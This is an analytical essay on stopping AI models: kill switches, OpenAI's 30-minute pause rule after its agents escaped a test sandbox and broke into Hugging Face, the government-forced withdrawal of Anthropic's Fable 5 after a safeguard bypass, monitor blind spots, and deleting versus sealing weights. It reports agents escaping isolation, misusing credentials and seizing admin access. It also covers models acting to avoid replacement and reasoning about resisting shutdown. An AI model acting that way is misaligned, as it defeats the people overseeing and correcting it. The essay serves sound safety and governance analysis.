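A paused model can be restored, but pausing it can still cause weeks of delay. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back parts of its research for weeks, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, one of them for 19 days. In both cases, switching the models back on was easy, but repairs, new safeguards and negotiations took time.

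### Five recoverable stops

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a well-prepared operator.

| Stop | What it halts | Speed | Who can order it | What a restart takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a task or session | One agent's current work | Seconds, if automatic | A monitor, the user or the operator | Reviewing the action and continuing, or starting again |
| Revoking credentials | The agent's access to other systems, while the model keeps running | Minutes, for credentials that staff know about | Whoever manages the accounts | Issuing new credentials |
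| Pausing a deployment | One model's service to its users | Minutes to hours | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Switching access back on, after any review |
| Shutting down servers | Everything running on those machines | Minutes | The data centre, or whoever controls the cloud account | Restarting the machines and reloading the weights |
| Switching to an older model | Use of the newer model, while the service continues | Seconds, if staff have prepared for it | The developer | Sending requests back to the newer model |

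Companies already sell tools for smaller shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the order will hold even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for credentials the tool controls. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents used login tokens that other people had left exposed on the internet, which OpenAI's administrators could not have revoked.

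OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how tasks are automatically interrupted on Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. If a monitor detects behaviour that may be unauthorised, it pauses the task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expects to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

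False alarms cause little disruption when the user decides, but the user is also the person who most wants the task finished. A reactor's owner has the same conflict of interest when deciding whether to inject seawater.

Shutting down servers is a blunter method. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not turn it off.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

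In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and of several other services.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents overloaded an internal software service on July 4. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had found another way to reach the internet. One team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the extent of the problem. Staff at the Salem reactor made a similar mistake in 1983, when they restarted it without noticing that its automatic shutdown system had failed.

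The new procedure, set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), has four steps:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If a detector finds something worrying, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the sequence of events.
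3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority.
4. Those teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected it. That delay would have been short enough in July. OpenAI later tested its current monitors on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. Other cases could move faster. During the July incident, one agent gave another six minutes to act. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

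The rule also requires OpenAI's staff to have evidence of safety before they let a suspicious run continue, whereas a reactor crew normally needs evidence of danger before it injects boron. This makes sense when a pause is cheap. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If pausing a test cost $50,000 (an illustrative figure) and the only benefit was avoiding that expense, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency was above roughly 0.3% to 1.3%. Counting the possible harm to other companies would lower the threshold further.

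Wider coverage may matter as much as the deadline. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs in July, but not the tests that went wrong. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, for any purpose. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

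The research pause took much longer than half an hour to undo. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and it restarted its largest run on August 28, 39 days after finding that its agents were involved in the break-in. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, restricting access to them without destroying them.

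OpenAI reports "great cost" but gives no total. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. As with boron after a real scram failure, much of that delay was not strictly a restart penalty, because OpenAI had to repair its test environments anyway.

OpenAI already lets software stop a customer's single task, but people still decide whether to pause a research run. This is justified because restarting a research run is more disruptive than restarting one task. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each false alarm paused one task, 1,000 users a day would have to review an action. If each one paused the whole deployment, the service would stop about every 86 seconds. Automatically shutting down a large system therefore requires a far more reliable signal than pausing one task.

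### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

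At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Customers could still use its other models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

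The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, although the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The harder problem was whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model. Under US rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, but a Fable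 5 user receives only answers, not the weights. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. A company made similar objections to the order in a lawsuit filed on June 23.

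Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirming that Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

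Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a figure for the losses caused by the withdrawal. It did some harm to security, because organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses went without it for at least two weeks. The evidence from ordinary users is anecdotal. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that three days had been enough for many people to come to love Fable 5 and miss it. But three days is hardly enough time for a hospital or a bank to reorganise its work around a model, so the withdrawal reveals little about what would be lost by stopping a model that people depend on.

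Anthropic maintains that the stop was unnecessary. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with the company.

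If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal was a spurious actuation that took 19 days to reverse. An order to destroy the models that evening, based on the same evidence, would have left nothing to restore when the government changed its mind.

### What the law requires

The June order did not require Anthropic to delete anything. The government can undo the effect of a licensing requirement by granting a licence or withdrawing the requirement.

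No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to maintain a tested way of stopping their models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models before release. The order expressly avoids authorising mandatory licensing or approval, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

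The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let federal officials order a company to disable a model that they judged capable of catastrophic harm. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill after the OpenAI incident, and the House has not passed it. A company could disable a model by taking it out of service while keeping its weights.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure, so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and neither this nor the stop procedure requires destroying the model.

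Some proposed reforms would make a government stop easier to reverse. The Atlantic Council article recommends that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a widely used model, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. This would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it would also weaken hold-down, because a dangerous model could return if officials had found nothing new to add to evidence that was already sufficient. Letting officials renew an order by showing that the original danger remained would avoid this.

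### Switching users to a weaker model

Under a proposal called safe fallback, developers would prepare to replace a dangerous model with a weaker one that they trust more. Regulators would require these preparations, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. The proposal is meant for a future in which AI systems set medication doses, manage food supplies and detect fraud, so that switching them off could cause deaths.

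Suppose many companies use one model to watch for cyberattacks, and its developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack themselves. The developer would notify its customers, send their requests to an older model and adjust the instructions to suit that model. The customers would put human experts on call. Once the developer had found and fixed the fault, it would bring the stronger model back.

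Preparations such as keeping a weaker model ready would make developers more willing to stop the main one. Suppose a stop would cost a tenth as much as the accident it might prevent, so that it is justified only if the chance of an accident is at least 10%. If a weaker model preserved 90% of the service's value, the stop would cost a hundredth as much as the accident, and the threshold would fall to 1%. Developers may not pay for these preparations voluntarily, however, because other people would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe.

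Anthropic already does something similar for individual requests. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If those abilities had been dangerous, switching to the older model would not have removed them. A fallback has to lack the fault that caused the stop, and a less capable model may still have it.

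The main objection is that people can come to depend on a model so much that even a recoverable stop is too disruptive. A company might lose little by going back one generation. But if developers came to distrust every model from the previous five years, the only safe replacement might be too weak for the work that people had since built around its successors. Some services also can't tolerate a delay of more than a few seconds, so the replacement would have to stay loaded on idle chips. The longer users go without an interruption, the less likely they are to know whether their own systems would work with an older model.

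Regular practice would help with the last problem. Developers could switch a small share of customers to the fallback for an hour and measure what failed, much as reactor staff test the boron system by pumping pure water through it. Rehearsing a return to a model several generations older would be harder, and the proposal has no good solution for that case. It also would not affect copies running on servers outside the developer's control.

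A good fallback would make a permanent stop less disruptive too, since users would already have another model to work with. It makes stopping easier but doesn't settle whether the stop should be reversible.

### One monitor behind several stops

Having five ways to stop a model helps only if no single fault defeats them all. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this problem for seven methods of making AI systems safe through training and design. They asked whether each method would probably fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

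The cheapest methods had nearly the same weaknesses. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training it on another AI's ratings and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model were both vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between the two systems. A developer who used all three methods would therefore have much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would provide.

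Other methods complemented each other better. One has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both clearly failed under only one of the seven conditions, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves dangerously in new situations.

These results are judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory. They did not measure how often any method fails, and they left monitoring out of the comparison. But their approach suits recoverable stops well, and one of their seven conditions applies directly: a method can fail because a developer is unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. For a shutdown method, those sacrifices include the restart penalty, and a company worried about that penalty may hold back all its high-penalty stops at once.

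The monitor is a more obvious shared weakness. Axios reports that Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage by its models. The company designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitor on them in 10 trials. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

Those numbers show how little protection repetition gives. The other 12 attacks were caught in some trials and missed in others, so the monitor must have succeeded in between 23% and 47% of all its checks. If each check had been an independent attempt with even the lower of those chances, only about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all 10 trials:

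40 × (1 − 0.23)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9

Nearly seven times as many did. The monitor was blind to certain kinds of attack, and running it again did not help.

A blind spot of this kind disables every stop that waits for the monitor's alarm. Suppose that a monitor misses one emergency in 10, and that staff then have two independent ways to stop the model, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. The chance that the model keeps running is:

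0.1 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1001

A third stop would lower this only to about 0.1000, whether or not it was permanent. A second monitor with unrelated blind spots would help much more. Even if it missed three emergencies in 10, the chance that both monitors missed the same one would be 0.03.

OpenAI's system has some of this diversity, because it examines a model's internal activity and actions as well as its written reasoning. Forlini notes that researchers have found cases where a model's written reasoning does not reflect what actually drives its behavior. But all the system's alerts go to the same few teams. If those teams misjudged an alarm, as OpenAI's staff misjudged the early warnings in 2026, they would not use any of the stops they control.

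Administrator accounts are another shared weakness. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent with that access might be able to block a stop command sent through the cluster, or start new copies of itself afterwards. A power switch that different staff operate from a separate network would still work.

People outside the company can also detect problems without relying on the developer's monitors. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert, although OpenAI did not connect the two until July 20. The government's order in June also followed a report by Amazon's researchers. Such reports can lead to a model being stopped only if they quickly reach someone with the authority to act.

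## Deleting a model's weights or keeping them

After halting every running copy of a model, a developer still has to decide whether to delete the weights or keep them. Deleting them provides hold-down, because nobody can then start the model again. Keeping them makes it possible to restart the model and to investigate what went wrong.

Both choices have precedents. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Anthropic's safety policy once called for deleting weights that the company could not protect from theft, but it no longer does. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases.

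### Erasing the copies or destroying the keys

The obvious method is to erase every stored copy of the weights. An ordinary delete command usually just marks the file's space as free, so the data stay until something overwrites them. Staff therefore have to overwrite or shred the drives. They also have to find every copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copies may be in several data centres, on cloud partners' servers and in backups. There may also be versions saved partway through training, adapted for particular customers or compressed to run on cheaper chips.

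Suppose that a model exists in 200 copies and that staff have a 99% chance of finding and erasing each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that no copy survives is only 13%:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If each deletion independently has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of deleting every copy of a model's weights is only about 82% when there are 200 copies. Good records of the copies, made before an emergency, therefore matter more than fast deletion during one. Anthropic's 2025 security rules, for example, called for strict control over copies of weights on the company's networks and limited storage to approved systems.

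The alternative is to keep the weights encrypted at all times and destroy the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years, on average, to guess it. Companies can hold keys in tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Wiping those devices makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups.

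Destroying the encryption key works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists. Servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an engineer or intruder with enough access could have saved one. Commercial key-management services also tend to wait days or weeks before destroying a key, which makes the method slower but gives the owner time to cancel a mistaken order.

| Condition | To erase every copy | To destroy the keys |
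|---|---|---|
| Staff have a full list | Of every copy of the weights | Of every copy of the keys and every unencrypted copy of the weights |
| No backup survives | Of the weights | Of the keys (encrypted backups of the weights do no harm) |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Necessary | Necessary, unless the thief has only encrypted files |
| The developer has not published the weights | Necessary | Necessary |
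| The encryption remains unbroken | Irrelevant | Necessary for as long as any encrypted copy exists |

If thieves have taken a model's encrypted weights without the key, the developer can't erase their copy, but it can make sure that the key never leaks to them. Staff can encrypt the company's own copy under a new key and then destroy the old one. This makes the stolen files useless and protects against the thieves as well as permanently deleting the weights would, while the developer keeps a working model.

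### What a developer could rebuild

Even a perfect deletion removes only one set of weights. A model retrained from the same data and code could have much the same abilities, though it would not be identical, because training starts from random numbers and large groups of chips don't always combine their results in the same order. Anyone who had saved a large collection of the old model's answers could also train another model to imitate them. If the developer had already trained a successor that way, some of the old model's abilities, and perhaps its faults, would remain in use.

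How long deletion keeps a model out of use depends on the cost of retraining it. According to a LexBlog post on the FTC's case against a small facial-recognition company, large companies could collect new data and rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks, though they would lose computing work worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. A leading language model costs far more to train. But training a model of any given ability tends to get cheaper, so deletion becomes less of an obstacle over time. As an illustration, if a model cost $500 million to train and the cost of matching it fell by two-thirds each year, a replacement would cost about $19 million after three years.

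A developer could make deletion last longer by destroying the training data and code as well. That would damage the developer's other work, and its researchers would still remember how they built the model.

### Models that US regulators ordered destroyed

The best-known FTC order concerned Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, the company turned on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, though it had promised to delete them. According to JOLT Digest, Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under a different name.

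The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts and the models it had built from users' uploads. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order set a 90-day deadline and covered any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from the improperly obtained data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had complied.

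The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first time the FTC had made a company delete work derived from such data, but Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to an earlier case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Mintz lists three later settlements that used it, with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

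Paravision's report is evidence only that the company told the FTC it had destroyed algorithms, though Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to their destruction. A reactor crew can measure the boron in a water sample, but an inspector has no comparable test to show that a file is gone, since someone could have copied it to another drive.

A more recent deletion is also known only from the company's own statements. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained facial-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026. The settlement imposed no fine, and Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. On April 7 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it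 told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models, as The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports. By then Clarifai had had the photos for about 12 years, ample time to earn money from the models or use them to develop later ones.

The FTC may order deletion less often in future. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", according to Law360, but added that every option remained available.

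These orders are weak precedents for a safety fallback because the FTC's aim was to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. Everalbum could have rebuilt the same model from photos it had permission to use without defeating that aim, but a model that was dangerous because of its abilities would be just as dangerous after a lawful rebuild. The 90-day deadline also shows that nobody was treating the models as an emergency. The orders do establish that a US regulator can get a company to agree to destroy a model, and that companies will certify that they have done it.

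### Anthropic's deletion step, and how it disappeared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, included a plan to delete model weights if security failed.

Under that version, a model needed stronger protection once Anthropic could no longer rule out certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would first look for equally effective temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

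If temporary measures were not enough to prevent misuse through its products, Anthropic would withdraw the model, substitute a weaker one and perhaps bring the original back later. If they were not enough to protect the weights from theft, the commitment was "we will delete model weights". Anthropic expected to need either step only rarely. It also promised not to train another model of equal or greater ability until its security was adequate, which would have kept it from rebuilding a deleted model.

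So the only permanent step in the policy was a response to theft. Misbehaviour by a model would not have triggered it unless the weights were also insecure. The change log lists no changes to this step in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so it probably dates from October 2024 or earlier.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains no deletion step. Anthropic's general explanation for the rewrite is that the overall danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused to improve its safety measures while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic remains free to pause a model's development or deployment, and promises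 to delay both in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

That reasoning applies to deletion too. Destroying one company's weights protects the public less if a rival's equally capable model is easier to steal, but there is still a case for it, because a thief with two possible targets has a better chance than a thief with one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not fulfil, but worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

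### The promise to preserve weights

In November 2025, even though the deletion step was still in force, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers any model deployed for significant internal use from then on. It would not cover a model that did something alarming in early testing, before anyone had relied on it.

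Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Some models have behaved badly when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Storing a model's weights is cheap, but keeping the model available to the public is expensive, and that cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models in service. Anthropic therefore still retires old models but keeps their weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, repeats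 the commitment to keep weights and the hope of making past models public again.

For about 16 weeks, until the February rewrite, Anthropic's two commitments could have conflicted. If the company had been unable to secure a released model's weights, one document would have required it to delete them and the other to preserve them, since the preservation promise has no stated exception for security. The rewrite removed the deletion step, which ended the conflict but left the current policy with no stated plan for weights the company cannot protect.

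Similar promises from other laboratories are harder to find. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise as going beyond anything he had seen elsewhere, and wanted the company to find practical ways to keep some access to old models. OpenAI also preserved the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in when it quarantined that model, but this was a decision about one model after one incident.

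### Theft and the pressure to restart

The main argument for deletion is that nobody can steal weights that no longer exist. The size of this benefit depends on how the weights would otherwise be stored. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing weights that staff use every day, or about 10% over ten years. If moving the weights to encrypted offline storage cuts the yearly chance to 0.01%, the ten-year chance falls to about 0.1%, and deleting the weights instead would remove only that remaining 0.1%.

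Even the stronger security standard in version 2.2 was not meant to stop government hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic, or employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights. A government that badly wanted a particular model might have a much better chance than one in 10,000 of stealing it. If the model could help someone cause a pandemic, even a small chance of theft would be a serious danger.

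Deletion also protects against the developer, which will want a profitable model back after withdrawing it. The people who judge whether the model is safe may work for that company. A voluntary promise to keep the model switched off could easily change, as Anthropic's commitment to delete insecure weights did when it was removed in a rewrite that cited competition. If the company has destroyed the weights, it cannot restart the model even if it changes its policy.

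A company under enough pressure to restart a dangerous model could still retrain it after deleting the weights, or release a newer model with the same fault. Deletion restrains a company most when the model was expensive to train and well ahead of the company's other models, which is also when the company would be least willing to delete it.

This reluctance is less dangerous than a reactor crew's reluctance to use boron, if the recoverable stops have worked. With no copy running and the weights offline, waiting a month before deletion adds only a month's risk of theft or restart, and it gives people time to discover a false alarm. The US government lifted its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks, so with a 30-day wait before any deletion, the controls would have ended before the weights were deleted.

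### Lost evidence and lost service

After an accident, a model's weights are the closest equivalent to the failed part of a machine. Investigators who have them can run the model again in isolation, change one feature of the situation at a time and examine the internal activity behind a bad decision. With only the logs, they can see what the model did but cannot test what it would have done in a different situation. At Kahl, engineers still had the relays, so they could trace the failed scram to a coating that had not cured properly. Without them, the same fault might have gone undetected at Monticello.

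A developer could investigate first and delete the weights afterwards. That would save most of the evidence, but investigators may not know when they have finished. Methods for examining a model's internal workings are still improving, so a question nobody can answer this year may be answerable in three years. If a similar fault appeared in a later model, staff would also want the old one for comparison.

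A better objection to keeping weights as evidence is that studying a dangerous model means running it. For every experiment, staff must decrypt the weights and load them onto chips, and a mistake in isolating the model could let it reach other systems. OpenAI's July incident began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Investigators may be safer relying on the records they already have if the model could escape from them.

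Users lose a useful service when the developer withdraws the model, whether or not the weights are kept. Deletion removes only the chance of getting the service back, so the loss of the service is a weaker argument against deletion than it first appears. If a withdrawn model has a 10% chance of returning, the expected loss to users from deleting it is about a tenth of what its return would be worth to them. The loss is larger after a false alarm, when the model would almost certainly have returned, and small for an old model that its developer has already replaced.

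### Could deletion wrong the model?

If a model has interests, destroying it might harm the model as well as its users. Anthropic is uncertain about this but thinks the possibility justifies some inexpensive precautions. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about being retired, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to particular models. Anthropic adopted a standard procedure and published guidance for users, but it does not promise to act on models' preferences in general.

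This kind of interview can't settle the question, because training shapes how a model talks about itself. A neutral answer could reflect real indifference or a trained habit of sounding calm.

It is also unclear what would have the interests. If it is the weights, deletion ends something that storage would preserve. If it is each conversation, something ends whenever a user closes a window, and preserving the weights does not prevent that. If it is the model's character, a successor trained to have a similar character might carry on much of what matters.

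The best argument for storing the weights is that if researchers later find good evidence that the model had interests, they could run it again and try to make amends. But someone who would treat the model badly could obtain the stored weights, and a model that nobody ever runs may gain nothing from being stored. On balance, the welfare argument favours keeping the weights when storage is secure, but it seems too uncertain to outweigh a substantial risk to people.

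### Could the threat of deletion make a model harder to stop?

Anthropic reports that some Claude models have taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other option. The company mainly responds by training models to accept replacement, but it also hopes that preserving their weights will make retirement less alarming to them.

Storing a model's weights instead of deleting them could give it a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose that a model values continuing to run at 1, storage at r and deletion at 0. If it complies with shutdown, the developer stores its weights. If it resists, it keeps running with probability q, and otherwise the developer deletes it. Complying is then worth r and resisting is worth q, so the model does better by complying whenever r is greater than q, as when r is 0.1 and q is 0.05. If the developer would delete the model either way, complying is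 worth 0, and resisting is better even with a 5% chance of success.

By the same reasoning, there is a problem with deleting only models that misbehave. The threat might discourage a first offence, but once a model had committed one and expected its developer to find out, the threat would no longer deter it from committing more.

This argument assumes that a model weighs its own survival in roughly this way, and nobody knows how often that is true. A model that wanted to achieve something in the world would gain little from storage, because it couldn't pursue that goal while stored. The model also has to believe the promise, and one trained on public documents may have learned both that Anthropic promises to preserve weights and that the company has revised its safety commitments several times. Preserving weights is a cheap way to reduce one motive for resistance, but for these reasons developers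 would be unwise to rely on it.

### Sealed storage

As a middle option between deletion and ordinary storage, a developer could encrypt the weights, move them offline and divide control of the key among several parties. In October 2024 Anthropic described similar controls it planned for everyday security, under which staff would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. But everyone involved would work for the same company, so these controls would do little to stop its management from restarting the model. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the industry call for controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around.

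A standard cryptographic method called secret sharing can enforce such an agreement. To let any three of five holders recover a key, software chooses two random numbers, a and b, and forms the curve

y = key + ax + bx²

Each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points are enough to determine the curve, including its value at x = 0, which is the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, because a different curve passes through them for each one. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, so two holders together learn nothing about the key.

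Choosing how many holders must agree involves a trade-off. Suppose that over some period each holder has a 5% chance of giving their share to the wrong people and a 5% chance of losing it, all independently.

| Who can open the storage | Chance that the wrong people can | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five together | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

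Requiring all five shares gives excellent protection against theft, but many stored models would probably be lost by accident, and any one holder could destroy a model by throwing away a share. Under the three-of-five rule, destroying the model takes three holders. Sealed storage therefore still allows deletion, but it postpones the decision and gives it to more people.

The figures depend on the holders being independent. If all five are executives of the developer, a single commercial pressure or court order could push them all to the same decision. A better group might include the developer, a government safety institute, an outside auditor and trustees in another country. Even these holders might all guard their shares with the same brand of hardware, or accept the same misleading safety report. They would also need written conditions for decrypting the weights, with separate rules for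 studying the model in an isolated laboratory and for returning it to public service. Once anyone has decrypted the weights for either purpose, the sharing scheme no longer protects that copy.

Whether deletion is worth more than a good seal comes down to a comparison. Let s be the chance that the wrong people open the storage, b the chance that they could get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, L the harm they would do and V the value of keeping the weights. Deletion is better if

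s × (1 − b) × L > V

With s at 0.12%, b at one half and L at $100 billion, the left side is about $60 million. A developer could reasonably think that understanding why a leading model had failed was worth more than that. If the harm might reach $10 trillion, the left side becomes $6 billion, and few models would be worth keeping. The estimate of b is lowest for a model that is far ahead of its competitors, so the case for deletion is strongest soon after such a model appears and weakens as others catch up.

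## Disabling chips and networks when a model cannot be reached

Deleting a model's weights, or encrypting them with a shared key, does not stop stolen copies, copies the developer has published or copies the model has made on other people's machines. To stop those, authorities would have to disable the chips they run on, cut the networks between them or switch off the power.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), the difficulty of shutting down a model's copies depends on where they are running. If they have reached only a few data centres, investigators may be able to trace them, perhaps by their internet addresses, and have the machines switched off. If they are running on personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), it is unclear whether anyone could shut them all down.

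A large model's size limits where it can run undetected. A 2-terabyte model would fill the graphics memory of about 125 gaming computers with 16-gigabyte cards, and it would run very slowly if those computers had to exchange data over home internet connections. The most capable models therefore run best in data centres, though smaller or compressed ones can run elsewhere.

### Chips that need a licence to keep working

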